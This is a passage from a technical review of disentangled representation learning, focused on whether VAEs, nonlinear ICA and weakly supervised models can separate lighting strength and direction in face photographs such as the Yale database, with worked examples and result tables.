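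None of these results tests whether a model separates lamp strength from lamp position. *L-VAE* (2025) uses a dataset that would allow such a test. The dataset, Falcor3D, has about 233,000 rendered images of a living room and records the intensity and direction of the light as separate factors.

### Traversals of photographs without recorded lighting

MIG and DCI need recorded factors, so researchers still compute such scores mainly on synthetic images. For example, *Disentangled Representation Learning via Flow Matching* (Chi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses DCI on rendered cars and simple shapes. For ordinary photographs, researchers name the components by eye. On CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 celebrity photographs, Chen, Li and colleagues labelled β-TCVAE components "brightness", "contrast" and "skin color", and used one component for both "smile" and "shadow". *Learning Disentangled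 Representations with Latent Variation Predictability* (2020) lists "brightness" and "lighting" as separate findings on the same photographs, which have no record of the lighting to confirm either.

Lang, Rahman and Liu (2026), in *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation*, propose a more systematic way to examine traversals. Their method changes one component in steps, decodes an image at each step, and computes how much each output value varies along the series. Averaging these variances over many starting images gives a heatmap, which for photographs shows which parts of the picture the component changes. They also train the model several times and match components between runs, because their order varies.

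A heatmap can rule out some readings. On the curved strip from the previous section, moving a lamp through −60, 0 and 60 degrees produces three times as much variance on surfaces facing 60 degrees to the side as at the centre. Changing the strength of a frontal lamp produces four times as much at the centre as on those surfaces. In a portrait, variance that stops at the edge of the skin would suggest skin colour or make-up, whereas a change in exposure should also affect the background.

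However, variance has no sign. Two traversals of the two-cheek example illustrate the loss:

| Traversal | Right and left cheek at each step | Variance of each cheek |
|---|---|---|
| Side lighting | (11, 103), (57, 57), (103, 11) | 2,116 |
| Overall brightness | (11, 11), (57, 57), (103, 103) | 2,116 |

The heatmaps for the two series are identical, although the light changes sides in one and the whole face brightens in the other. A signed map, which records whether each pixel gets brighter or darker, would distinguish them. But even a signed map shows only how the decoder's output changes when someone changes a component. It cannot establish that the encoder changes that component, and no other, when a real lamp moves.

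In *Commutator-Induced Uncertainty in VAEs*, Dehdarirad, Felsberg and colleagues (2026) test pairs of components instead. They apply two latent changes in one order, then in the other, and compare the decoded images. In an ordinary VAE the images are always identical, because adding the changes in either order gives the same latent point. Their model represents changes as matrices, for which order can matter, and on CelebA they found pairs where it did.

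Brightening a lamp and then moving it gives the same picture as moving it and then brightening it. A clear difference between the two orders would therefore count against reading a pair of components as lamp strength and lamp position. No difference would be weak support, since many unrelated pairs of changes, such as a darker background and a wider smile, also give the same picture in either order.

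## Why unlabelled images do not fix the components

The VAEs in the previous section learned lighting components from images alone, and on rendered faces those components often seemed to follow the lamp. A theorem by Locatello and colleagues shows that components that each mix the lamp with something else would have fitted the same images equally well. Some influence besides the data must therefore favour one set of components over the other, and a lighting reading is only as reliable as that influence.

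### Two models of the same pictures

Suppose that a collection of face photographs has two independent factors, illumination level z₁ and light direction z₂, and that each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A "separated" model stores these two numbers. A "mixed" model stores the combinations from the discussion of independence at the start:

a = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and b = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

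The combinations a and b each have variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1, and their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0. Because a and b are jointly Gaussian, zero covariance makes them independent, so together they have the same distribution as z₁ and z₂.

| Photograph | Separated model (z₁, z₂) | Mixed model (a, b) |
|---|---|---|
| Bright, lit from the right | (1, 1) | (1.41, 0) |
| Bright, lit from the left | (1, −1) | (0, 1.41) |
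| Dim, lit from the right | (−1, 1) | (0, −1.41) |
| Dim, lit from the left | (−1, −1) | (−1.41, 0) |

The mixed model's decoder first undoes the rotation by computing z₁ = (a + b)/√2 and z₂ = (a − b)/√2, then applies the separated model's decoder. Both models produce the same pictures equally often, so no number of additional photographs could distinguish between them.

Their traversals look quite different, though. Raising z₁ brightens the face and leaves the light where it is. Raising a from −1.41 to 1.41, with b at zero, turns a dim face lit from the left into a bright face lit from the right. Most people would call the mixed description unnatural because they know that a lamp's brightness and position can be adjusted separately, but the pixels don't contain that information.

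### Beyond the bell curve

The rotation problem is specific to Gaussian (bell-curve) factors. If level and direction were each spread evenly between 0 and 1, the photographs would fill a square in the latent space, and rotating it by 45 degrees would give a diamond. The rotated coordinates would no longer be independent, because an extreme value of one would force the other towards the middle. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti explain in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (2023) that non-Gaussian factors are identifiable for this reason when the mixing is linear. Factors are identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions determine them, up to harmless changes such as relabelling or rescaling. Independent component analysis (ICA) finds non-Gaussian factors by looking for independent components.

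A neural decoder isn't linear, and this removes the protection. Locatello and colleagues' proof first stretches each factor separately until it follows a bell curve, then rotates, and then undoes the stretching:

| Level and direction | After stretching | After rotating | After undoing the stretching |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0.50, 0.50) |
| (0.9, 0.5) | (1.28, 0) | (0.91, 0.91) | (0.82, 0.82) |
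| (0.5, 0.9) | (0, 1.28) | (0.91, −0.91) | (0.82, 0.18) |
| (0.9, 0.9) | (1.28, 1.28) | (1.81, 0) | (0.97, 0.50) |

The new coordinates still fill the unit square evenly and are still independent, but each depends on both level and direction. The same steps work for any two or more independent factors that have a probability density. Infinitely many rotations are suitable, and each gives a model in which every component varies with every factor at almost every point.

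ICA researchers had met the problem two decades earlier. Hyvärinen and Pajunen, in *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis* (1998, with full results in a 1999 journal paper), showed that there are always infinitely many solutions if nothing limits the mixing functions. One of their constructions implies that any measured variable can pass as an independent component, a conclusion that *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls absurd.

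The construction for two pixels uses the brightness of the right cheek as the first component. The second component is the left cheek's brightness rank among all photographs with the same right-cheek brightness, from 0 for the darkest left cheek to 1 for the brightest. The ranks are spread evenly whatever the right cheek's brightness, so the two components are independent. Together they determine both pixels. Independence alone therefore gives no reason to prefer the lamp to the right cheek's brightness as a factor.

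According to Locatello's thesis, *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (2021), Hyvärinen and Pajunen constructed alternative solutions, and the later theorem shows that some alternatives are completely entangled with the original. A representation that is disentangled with respect to the original must then be entangled with respect to such an alternative, and vice versa. The theorem covers only independent factors, although *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* says a similar result should hold for dependent ones.

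### More than 12,000 trained models

The theorem leaves open whether existing methods happen to prefer the separated description. Locatello and colleagues tested this with six kinds of VAE, including β-VAE, FactorVAE and β-TCVAE. They trained each at six penalty strengths on seven data sets, with 50 random seeds per setting, for a total of 12,600 models. The seed determines the network's starting weights and other random choices in training. All the models had the same architecture and ten latent components.

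They then tried to predict the models' disentanglement scores. The choice among the six methods explained 37 percent of the variance in scores, on average. Adding the penalty strength raised this to 59 percent, and the seed accounted for the remaining 41 percent. A lucky run at a poor setting often beat an unlucky run at a good one. A published lighting component from a single run is therefore weak evidence about the method, even when the component itself is good.

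Seeds would matter less if researchers could recognise a good run without labels. Locatello and colleagues compared disentanglement scores with quantities that need no labels, such as reconstruction error and estimated total correlation, and found no clear pattern. They also chose settings by their scores on one data set and used them on another. When they used the same metric on both data sets, the chosen model did at least as well as a randomly picked one in 59.3 percent of trials. When the metric also changed, this fell to 54.9 percent, only slightly better than chance.

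They also found that stronger penalties on dependence generally made the values drawn from the encoder's bell curves less dependent on each other, but made the means of those curves more dependent. Researchers usually read the means as the components, so the penalty doesn't guarantee that the components they interpret are independent.

SmallNORB, a data set of toy photographs, is the only one of the seven that records lighting as a factor. Good settings did not transfer to it from the other data sets, and the scores agreed only mildly on it. As with the rendered faces, each score combines lighting with other factors, here the toy's category and viewing angles. SmallNORB also records lighting as one of six conditions, without separate values for strength and direction. A separate score for lighting would therefore show whether a model distinguishes the six conditions, but not whether it separates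 brightness from lamp position.

### When side light is also dim light

So far the factors have been independent, but in face photographs side light is usually also dim light. In Träuble and colleagues' models, which mixed correlated size and viewing angle, one component typically followed the correlation, changing both factors together. The other changed size in the direction that was unusual for a given angle.

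Each pair of factors has a mixing score, which is higher when the two factors are harder to separate. The table gives the score for the correlated pair, with the median for the other pairs in brackets.

| Data set | Strongest correlation | Weakest correlation | No correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rendered objects (size and angle) | 0.38 (0.09) | 0.13 (0.09) | 0.08 (0.08) |
| Flat shapes (rotation and position) | 0.17 (0.13) | 0.14 (0.13) | 0.11 (0.13) |
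| Robot arm (two joints) | 0.20 (0.16) | 0.17 (0.15) | 0.16 (0.15) |

Correlation increased the mixing in all three, but the effect was large only for the rendered objects. Standard scores averaged over all factors did not reveal it.

In lighting, the correlation can be very strong. On the curved strip from the kernel PCA section, a fixed-strength lamp's angle and the total brightness have a correlation of −0.97 across the four positions from 0 to 90 degrees. If lamp strength or skin reflectance also varied a little, the photographs would form a narrow band around this trend. By analogy with Träuble and colleagues' models, one component would run from bright frontal light to dim side light, and the other would show whether a face was brighter or darker than usual for that lamp position. Neither would be the lamp's position, though a viewer might well name them "illumination" and "skin tone".

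With lamps on both sides, level and azimuth follow an arc instead of a line. Träuble and colleagues' proof covers dependence of any shape, as long as both factors vary. Their experiments used only straight-line trends, so the prediction for two-sided lighting is less certain.

Their models retained information about the factors even though the latent axes mixed them. The best model could encode and rebuild objects with combinations of size and angle that never occurred in training, and the latent positions of these objects extended the grid formed by the training images. A linear regression on 100 labelled images realigned the axes with the factors and lowered the mixing score from 0.38 to 0.17. The Yale photographs have the labels needed to make this correction for lamp position, but not for lamp strength.

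However, labels don't help if the method still requires independent components. *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (2021) shows that no method can store correlated factors in independent parts of a latent space, even with every label available. If dim light and side light are correlated in the images, components that accurately record them must be correlated too. The paper instead proposes requiring independence only once the factors' values are known, much like the condition of Almudévar and Ortega.

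### What the theorem leaves room for

*A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that the theorem ignores any structure that real image-forming processes may have, and Locatello and colleagues never concluded that learning factors without labels is hopeless. A method can use this structure through an inductive bias, which is a built-in preference for some solutions over others. If the bias doesn't suit the data, the method will reliably find the wrong description.

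VAEs already have a bias of this kind in their encoder's noise. Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, tested its importance by replacing the encoder's separate bell curves with a flexible distribution that lets the noise in different components be related, while keeping the pressure towards independent components the same. The average DCI disentanglement score of β-VAE fell from 0.53 to 0.18 on rendered objects and from 0.19 to 0.10 on flat shapes. The ordinary β-VAE's scores varied widely between seeds, but the drop appeared on both data sets and on all five scores. So VAEs probably succeed on rendered faces in large part because of this noise, which the theorem leaves out.

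Researchers have since proved that factors are identifiable under certain explicit assumptions. These proofs support reading the components as lighting factors only if images of faces under a moving lamp satisfy those assumptions.

### Equal steps in scene and image

Horan and colleagues assume that the factors are non-Gaussian and that the mapping from factors to images is locally isometric, meaning that a small step of a given size in the factors changes the image by the same amount everywhere and in every direction. In symbols, JᵀJ = I, where each column of the matrix J holds the change in every pixel per unit of one factor. They allow each factor to be rescaled separately and the results to be mixed linearly before the isometry condition applies.

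Horan and colleagues' method runs PCA within small neighbourhoods of similar images and joins the results into one flat map, whose coordinates are linear mixtures of the factors. ICA then separates the factors. They proved that this works given unlimited images. On the generated cats from the Isomap section, the mean correlation between components and factors was 0.97, against 0.39 for one of the neural networks they tested. The method also succeeded on all eight realistic image sets, including bedrooms that varied in viewpoint and illumination. However, the "illumination" factor was a direction that PCA had found inside an image generator, so the result does not show that the method can recover a lamp setting.

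Horan and colleagues cite a proof by Donoho and Grimes to defend the assumption for faces, but that proof concerns changing expressions. For lighting, we can check the assumption directly by writing the image as x = a·s(θ), where a is the lamp's strength and s(θ) is the image under a lamp of strength 1 at azimuth θ. Changing θ then changes the pixels in proportion to a, so Isomap would spread such images into a fan. Rescaling a and θ separately cannot remove this effect.

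A fan can lie flat without stretching, so the method would still produce a map, but its axes would run straight across the fan. One axis might run from left-lit to right-lit and the other from dim to bright frontal light, much like the side and frontal components in PCA. No linear mixture of these axes gives lamp strength and azimuth, so it would be wrong to read them that way even though the map is accurate.

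### Help from a second measurement

According to the 2026 survey *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*, identifiability can be recovered only with extra structure, usually by observing an auxiliary variable u. For photographs, u might be the time or the shooting session. In *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019) proved that a VAE can identify its factors if they are independent for each value of u and their distributions change enough as u changes.

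In the rotation example, suppose level has a variance of 4 and direction a variance of 1 in the morning session, and the two variances swap in the afternoon. The covariance of the mixed components a and b is half of level's variance minus direction's, which is 1.5 in the morning and −1.5 in the afternoon. The mixed model therefore fails the test of independence within each session, although the two covariances cancel over the whole day. For flexible decoders, the theorem needs at least three sessions when only the variances of two factors change, and at least five when their means change too.

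If only the means change, the covariance stays at zero in every session, so the rotation remains possible. Khemakhem and colleagues proved that bell-curve factors cannot be separated in that case. In simulations with 40 segments and five factors whose means and variances both changed, their model's components had a mean correlation above 0.95 with the true factors. An ordinary VAE, a β-VAE and a β-TCVAE failed to recover the factors.

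The Yale photographs contain little that could serve as u. The sitter's identity is available, but every sitter faced the same 64 lamp positions, so identity does not change the distribution of light direction. Darker skin lowers image brightness, but by the same proportion under every lamp. On a logarithmic scale this shifts only the mean, which is not enough for bell-curve factors. The lamp's number would be informative, but it is a label for the lamp's position.

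Snapshots with a recorded place or time could fit better. The strength of the light might vary widely outdoors and little in a studio, while its direction might vary more in the studio. Strength and direction would still have to be independent within each place. Low evening sun would break that condition because it is dim and also comes from the side.

### Factors with perpendicular effects

Other recent proofs make assumptions about how factors produce an image and need no second measurement. *Mechanistic Independence* (2025) and *Diverse Influence Component Analysis* (2025) both take this approach, and the latter also reviews earlier versions. One earlier version assumes that each factor adds its own contribution to the image. This can suit a scene of separate objects, but it does not fit lamp strength and position, because strength multiplies the pattern that position creates. Taking the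 logarithm of each pixel turns this product into a sum, except in black shadows.

Simon and colleagues state conditions that are easier to check for a lamp. The first is that different factors change the image in perpendicular directions, meaning that multiplying any two factors' patterns of change pixel by pixel and summing the products gives zero. The second is that every combination of factor values within fixed ranges can occur, even if some are rare. Together with some smoothness conditions, these identify the factors even when they are correlated. In a test of 720 neural networks on simulated data, networks with the perpendicularity constraint often recovered the factors almost perfectly, while those without it consistently failed.

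For the lamp, the two patterns of change are s(θ) for strength and a·s′(θ) for azimuth, where s′ is the rate of change with the angle. Their product summed over pixels is a/2 times the rate at which the sum of squared pixel values changes as the lamp moves. Strength and position therefore have perpendicular effects only if moving the lamp leaves that sum unchanged. On the curved strip it does not:

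| Lamp azimuth | Sum of squared brightness (strength 1) | Angle between the effects of strength and azimuth |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.57 | 90° |
| 30° | 1.53 | 96° |
| 60° | 1.26 | 111° |
| 90° | 0.79 | 130° |

If we replace lamp strength with image brightness, measured as the square root of that sum, the effects are perpendicular at every angle. Changing this brightness scales the whole picture, and moving the lamp at constant brightness changes only the pattern. The first condition therefore fits illumination level, the name Winant and colleagues chose, better than lamp strength.

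But the second condition then fails. If the lamp's strength ranges from 100 to 200 at every position, image brightness on the strip ranges from 125 to 251 under a frontal lamp and from 89 to 177 with the lamp at 90 degrees, so no side-lit image has a brightness of 251. Strength and position do occur in all combinations, but their effects aren't perpendicular, so neither pair meets both conditions.

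Simon and colleagues treat perpendicular effects as part of the definition of a separate factor, not as a property to verify in each data set. By that definition, lamp strength and lamp position are not separate factors, even though a photographer sets them with separate controls. Anyone who thinks of factors as things that can be set independently will probably reject the definition for lighting, though someone who wants to describe how a picture looks may prefer it.

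The strength of the lamp never varied in the Yale photographs, and Simon and colleagues state that factors which never vary separately cannot be identified as separate without further supervision. The proof also requires different factor values to give different images, but at an elevation of 90 degrees every azimuth puts the lamp in the same position, directly overhead. Finally, it requires pixel values to change smoothly, but a pixel abruptly stops darkening when it enters an attached shadow.

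A photographer could build an image set that comes much closer to the assumptions by keeping the lamp at eye level, varying its strength, and raising the range of strengths as the lamp moves to the side. On the strip, the range would have to be 11 percent higher at 60 degrees and 41 percent higher at 90 degrees. Every image brightness between 125 and 251 would then occur at every lamp position. Apart from the abrupt shadow edges, the theorem would apply, but it would identify image brightness and azimuth, so lamp strength would still need a label.

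## Yale faces with pairs, comparisons or partial labels

When kernel PCA was fitted to the Yale photographs alone, changing the lamp's azimuth changed both of its leading components. Many descriptions can fit the same images equally well, so other researchers have added a little information about the lighting, such as which photographs were lit by the same lamp. Each kind of information supports a different claim about the components.

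### Two sets of faces matched by lamp

Damianou, Lawrence and Ek (2016), in *Multi-view Learning as a Nonparametric Nonlinear Inter-Battery Factor Analysis*, used photographs of six people from the original Yale collection, all in one pose. They split the people into two sets of three, A and B, and paired each photograph in set A with one in set B taken under the same lamp. They paired the people at random. With 64 lamps and three people per set, this makes 192 pairs.

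The pairing adds only the fact that the two photographs in each pair belong together. The model receives no lamp angles and no hint that the common element is light. But the researchers arranged the sets so that the lamp is reliably the only thing paired photographs have in common. Anything that depends on the lamp alone therefore counts as common, including its direction and any difference in strength between the strobes.

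The model is a Gaussian process, which predicts the image at a latent point from the images at nearby points. A kernel determines how strongly two points are linked:

k(x, x′) = exp(−½ Σ wⱼ(xⱼ − x′ⱼ)²)

Both sets share the same latent points, but the model learns separate weights wⱼ for each set. Suppose two points differ by 2 in dimension 5 and agree in all the others. If set A gives dimension 5 a weight of 1, the similarity of the points is e⁻² ≈ 0.14, so set A can have quite different faces at the two points. If set B gives it a weight of 0, the similarity is 1, and set B has the same image at both points. Dimension 5 is then private to set A. A dimension is shared if it has a clear weight in both sets. Training penalises unnecessary dimensions in each set and drives their weights almost to zero, so nobody has to choose the number of shared dimensions in advance.

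The fitted model had three shared dimensions, plus a fourth with negligible weight. Most of the other dimensions were private. The photographs formed three clusters, one for each person, in the two main private dimensions of set A. When Damianou and colleagues varied the shared dimensions one at a time, dimension 1 moved the light sideways, dimension 3 moved it up and down, and dimension 2 changed the overall brightness.

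They also trained a similar model on unpaired photographs of one person, and it again learned three main dimensions with a similar layout. So the pairing made it possible to separate the structure of the lighting from the differences between people, but was not needed to find that structure.

### Why a direction might need a brightness dimension

The lamp's strength never varied on purpose, so the brightness dimension needs an explanation. Damianou and colleagues noticed that the photographs lie on a half sphere in the three shared dimensions, like the lamps on the rig. A point on such a surface has three coordinates, but two of them determine the third. If x and y are the lamp's sideways and upward coordinates, the coordinate towards the camera is

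z = √(1 − x² − y²)

The lamp's third coordinate, z, is 1 for a frontal lamp and 0.5 for a lamp 60 degrees to the side at eye level. On the curved strip from the kernel PCA section, the total brightness was 1 + cos θ, or 1 + z. Dimension 2 is therefore probably z, which people see as brightness. If so, all three dimensions describe a single factor, light direction, and none describes lamp strength. Comparing dimension 2 with z values calculated from the recorded angles would test this.

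Varying dimension 2 alone leads off the half sphere into a region without photographs. The model's best prediction there is a weighted sum of training images, so a face that darkens smoothly may again be a blend.

The pairing also does not determine the axes within the shared space. If two shared dimensions have equal weights, rotating them changes neither the kernel nor the fit. The experiment strongly supports the claim that the shared dimensions as a group encode the lamp, but the evidence for claims about single dimensions comes from traversals.

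As a final check, Damianou and colleagues took a photograph from set A, found its six nearest neighbours in the shared dimensions, and generated the corresponding images from set B. In their published examples, the lighting matches and the nearest neighbours typically show different people, which is good evidence that the shared dimensions do not encode identity. However, they reported no success rate, and all the photographs came from the training set. Photographs of a seventh person would have made a harder test. Each lamp also appears in only three pairs, so at least three of every six neighbours must be lit by a different lamp and can match the lighting only approximately.

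### Comparing three photographs at a time

Comparisons can also be about a chosen property of the light. Karaletsos and colleagues extended their VAE with answers to questions about three photographs, such as which of two has a lamp azimuth more similar to that of the first. They also asked about elevation and about the person's identity. If d(i, j) is the distance between photographs i and j in latent space, the model gives the answer "j is more similar to i than l is" the probability

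e^(−d(i, j)) / (e^(−d(i, j)) + e^(−d(i, l)))

A single distance measure is not enough for every question about which photographs are similar. Suppose photograph i shows Ann lit from the left, j shows Ann lit from the right, and l shows Ben lit from the left. If one component represents the person and another the light's direction, and a difference in either adds 3 to the distance, then j and l are both at distance 3 from i. The model therefore gives each a probability of 0.5, whatever the question. Karaletsos and colleagues let the model learn a mask for each question, which weights each component between 0 and 1. If the azimuth mask keeps only the lighting component, the distance from i becomes 3 for j and 0 for l, and the model gives l, the correct answer, a probability of 0.95.

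The table shows how well the whole description predicted each property on the 300 held-out photographs. The models had 100,000 answers per question unless the table gives another number.

| Questions used in training | Identity error | Azimuth error | Elevation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain VAE) | 18.2% | 20.4° | 10.5° |
| Azimuth only, no mask | 18.7% | 16.4° | 10.2° |
| All three, no masks | 9.7% | 19.8° | 10.0° |
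| All three, with masks | 9.0% | 13.8° | 6.5° |
| All three, with masks, 500,000 answers each | 7.3% | 14.1° | 6.0° |

Questions about azimuth alone reduced the azimuth error and changed little else. Adding the other two questions without masks undid most of that gain, as one would expect if the questions conflicted over the same distance. With masks, all three errors fell.

A component with a large weight only in the azimuth mask gets its name from the question, so no one has to guess the name from a row of pictures. But the researchers chose to split direction into azimuth and elevation, so they can't claim that split as a discovery about faces.

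Each answer contains little information, but there were 100,000 answers per question, so each of the 2,114 training photographs appears in about 142 comparisons for every question. Karaletsos and colleagues also simulated the answers from the recorded angles, so there were no human mistakes. People might find it hard to judge which of two strangers' faces is lit from an elevation more similar to that of a third.

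### About 180 pairs

Chen and Batmanghelich (2020), in *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement by Pairwise Similarities*, needed far fewer comparisons. They gave a VAE a similarity between 0 and 1 for some pairs of photographs. This similarity was exp(−δ²/σ²), where δ is the difference between the two lamp azimuths. One component had to account for these similarities, so photographs with similar azimuths needed similar values on it. A β-VAE penalty on that component alone discouraged it from storing anything else.

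They supplied similarities for 0.01 percent of all possible pairs. With 1,903 training photographs, that is about 181 pairs if each pair counts once. Those pairs include at most 362 photographs, so at least four in five photographs were in none of them.

The table compares the methods on 513 held-out photographs. The mutual information gap (MIG) covers only azimuth, so scores on other factors cannot mask a poor lighting component. R² is the share of the variance in azimuth that a single component predicts.

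| Method | MIG for azimuth | R² for azimuth |
|---|---|---|
| Plain VAE | 0.02 | 0.397 |
| β-VAE | 0.07 | 0.760 |
| FactorVAE | 0.06 | 0.699 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.29 | 0.692 |
| With pairwise similarities | 0.42 | 0.968 |

The comparison gave the unsupervised methods an advantage, because Chen and Batmanghelich picked, for each one, the component with the most information about azimuth and the settings that performed best on the held-out photographs. If the azimuths were evenly spread, an R² of 0.968 would mean a typical error of about 13 degrees. That is close to the 13.8 degrees of the masked model above, which used its whole description and 300,000 answers.

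Brightness can explain some of why the gap is only 0.42 when the prediction is so accurate. Suppose there are 16 equally likely azimuths, eight on each side, and one component stores the azimuth perfectly, which takes 4 bits. Suppose also that another component stores the face's brightness, and that the face darkens equally as the light moves to either side. Brightness then provides 3 of the 4 bits, everything about the azimuth except the side, so the gap is (4 − 3)/4 = 0.25 even though the azimuth component is perfect.

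Varying the azimuth component changed the lighting but not the person. Chen and Batmanghelich found that the method is sensitive to errors in the similarities, though it still matched or beat the unsupervised methods with added noise of variance up to 0.1 (a standard deviation of about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1). With so few pairs, mistakes by human judges could matter a good deal.

### Six labelled photographs per person

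Labels remove the remaining doubt about what a component is supposed to mean. In *Learning Disentangled Representations with Semi-Supervised Deep Generative Models*, Siddharth, Paige and colleagues (2017) labelled six photographs of each of the 38 people with the person's identity and the light direction. That makes 228 labelled photographs, an average of about 3.6 for each of the 64 lamps. The model has one variable for identity, one for lighting, and others without a fixed meaning.

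For an unlabelled photograph, training maximises the usual VAE objective. For a labelled one, the known identity and direction replace the model's own estimates, and an extra term rewards the encoder for predicting them:

total = Σ (unlabelled objective) + γ Σ (labelled objective + α log q(labels | image))

The factor γ keeps thousands of unlabelled images from outweighing a few labels. Siddharth and colleagues chose γ so that the labelled photographs together counted as much as the unlabelled ones.

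Siddharth and colleagues measured the lighting error as the angle between the predicted and true directions, and compared their network trained on partial labels with one trained on labels for every photograph. They also generated faces in which either the lighting or the person changed while the other variables stayed fixed. Earlier work on the same faces had built in the shading rule for matte surfaces. Siddharth and colleagues left it out, so the network had to learn from examples how light from a given direction produces shadows.

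Training ties the lighting variable to recorded light directions, so its name is justified, and the remaining question is how accurate it is. Even if it is accurate, the unnamed variables may also contain lighting information. Changing the lighting variable would then relight the face only partly.

### Batches in which one thing changes

With rendered faces, the experimenter can control each factor instead of labelling it. In *Deep Convolutional Inverse Graphics Network*, the 20 faces in each training batch differ in only one respect: the head's azimuth, its elevation, the light's azimuth, or the identity and other properties of the face. The model has one component for each of the first three and uses the remaining 197 for the last.

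Suppose the encoder gives the three images in a lighting batch head azimuth values of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 and lighting values of −1, 0 and 1. Before decoding, the method replaces each head azimuth value with the batch mean, 0.3, and likewise averages every other component except lighting. The decoder can then reproduce the differences between the images only from the lighting values. The method also pushes the encoder's head azimuth values gently towards 0.3, so that they respond less when only the light changes.

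The network receives the name of the factor that varies in each batch, but never an angle. These names define the lighting component as whatever changes in the lighting batches. That one component must account for every effect of moving the lamp, including any change in overall brightness, as a component for lamp azimuth should.

The same design could separate lamp strength from lamp position by adding batches in which only the strength varies and giving them their own component. The Yale photographs have no such variation, but one could imitate it by multiplying all the pixel values in each copy of a photograph by a different factor, provided that the values are proportional to light intensity.

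### Swapping the lighting and checking for leaks

A model that separates lighting from identity should be able to swap the lighting between images of two people. Mathieu, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Disentangling factors of variation in deep representations using adversarial training*, built this swap into the training. Their encoder splits each image into an identity part and a remainder, using only identity labels.

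The training has two tasks. In the first, the decoder rebuilds a photograph of Ann from its own remainder and the identity part of another photograph of Ann, so the identity part must work for any photograph of Ann. In the second, the decoder combines the remainder of Ann's photograph with Ben's identity part. There may be no photograph of Ben in that pose and light to compare with, so a second network, the discriminator, checks whether the result looks like a real photograph of Ben. Without this task, the decoder could ignore the identity part and take everything from the remainder.

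Mathieu and colleagues trained the model on the 28 people of the extended Yale database, in all nine poses. In the swaps they judged by eye, lighting and pose moved correctly from one person to the other. They then trained a separate classifier to identify the person from each part of the description alone. On test images, it was wrong 0.08 percent of the time with the identity part and 96.4 percent of the time with the remainder, the same error rate as guessing at random among 28 people.

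This leakage test can help distinguish lighting from the brightness of the picture. Suppose one person's skin reflects twice as much light as another's, so that under the same lamps the mean brightness of their pictures is spread evenly from 0 to 100 and from 0 to 50. A classifier given only the brightness could assign every value above 50 to the first person and the rest to the second, and it would be right 75 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A remainder that stored raw brightness would therefore leak some information about identity, but the classifier in the test detected none.

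The remainder holds pose as well as lighting, so passing the test does not make it a lighting component. Mathieu and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not prevent the factors inside the remainder from being highly entangled. The reported classification tested only for identity. Trying to predict the lamp's direction from the identity part would show whether that part also contains lighting information.

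Hadad, Wolf and Shahar (2017), in *Two-Step Disentanglement for Financial Data*, obtained nearly the same numbers with a simpler method. They first trained an identity classifier and froze it, then trained the remainder against a network that tried to recognise the person from it. Identifying the person from the remainder failed 96.3 percent of the time. Low leakage evidently does not guarantee good swaps, though. Lighting transferred almost perfectly, but pose did not, and they judged their pictures visibly worse than those of Mathieu and colleagues.

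Hadad and colleagues also examined the remainder on simple artificial images of a rectangle on a background whose upper and lower halves could each be black or white. Their method's remainder had two principal components, with 61 and 39 percent of the variance, which matches the two hidden factors. The earlier method's remainder had four components with about a quarter of the variance each, so its structure did not indicate the number of factors. Both methods had passed the leakage test on these images.

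The Yale photographs allow a stricter swap test because almost every person appears under every lamp. If a model puts Ann's lighting on Ben, there is usually a real photograph of Ben in that lighting to compare with the output. Karaletsos and colleagues made one such comparison with their masked model, using a photograph from outside the training set. The swapped face had roughly the right light and the right mouth, but it kept the first person's eyebrows, and its skin shading mixed both photographs. They suggest that the model confuses eyebrows with lighting because eyebrows are often in shadow. Averaging the pixel error over many such swaps would replace the judgement by eye with a measurement.

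### When matched images share more than the light

Matching works on the Yale faces because the paired images show different people. *UniLight* (Zhang, Georgiev and colleagues, 2025) matched four descriptions of the light in the same scene: a photograph, a text, a map of the light falling on each surface, and an environment map, which is a 360-degree picture of the incoming light. Separate encoders learned to give matching descriptions similar codes. The training data came from 8,020 environment maps, each with nine views in different directions.

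These partners share a scene as well as its lighting, so an encoder could match many of them by recognising the room. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a second task, predicting the light's spherical harmonics (the functions used earlier to predict PCA components) from the code. The table shows how well a description of one kind retrieved its partner of another kind from 603 candidates.

| Harmonics the code must predict | Correct partner ranked first | Median rank of the partner |
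|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2% | 15.5 |
| Up to degree 1 | 20.7% | 14.2 |
| Up to degree 3 | 24.9% | 9.8 |
| Up to degree 5 | 24.1% | 10.2 |

Most of the improvement in first-place matches came from degree 1, which adds only the constant and the three linear harmonics. These are enough to represent the light's main direction. If the test set also has nine views per environment map, its 603 candidates come from 67 scenes. A model that identified every scene but used no information about light direction would rank the right view first one time in nine, or 11 percent. The result without direction supervision is close to 11 percent, although its median rank suggests that the model often got the scene wrong too.

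Zhang and colleagues also rotated environment maps and found that the code became less similar to the original as the angle grew. The code as a whole therefore contains information about light direction, but the test does not identify any of its 4,096 numbers as a direction component.

Separating lighting cleanly from everything else may be the wrong aim, even with good supervision. Zhu, Pochimireddy and colleagues (2026), in *Lighting-Aware Representation Learning under Controllable Lighting Variation*, consider strict separation too strong an assumption, because lighting and content are often related in real images. They rendered views of a virtual house under ten lighting conditions and divided each image's description into three parts. The lighting part is trained to group images by their lighting label, the content part to group views of the same place, and the joint part to do both.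 The joint part is meant to capture effects such as shadows and reflections, which depend on both the light and the objects.

The shadow a nose casts depends on both the lighting and the face. A model with a decoder can draw this shadow without a joint part, because the decoder can combine a lamp component with an identity component. Zhu and colleagues' model has no decoder, so the description itself must contain any such interaction that later tasks need.

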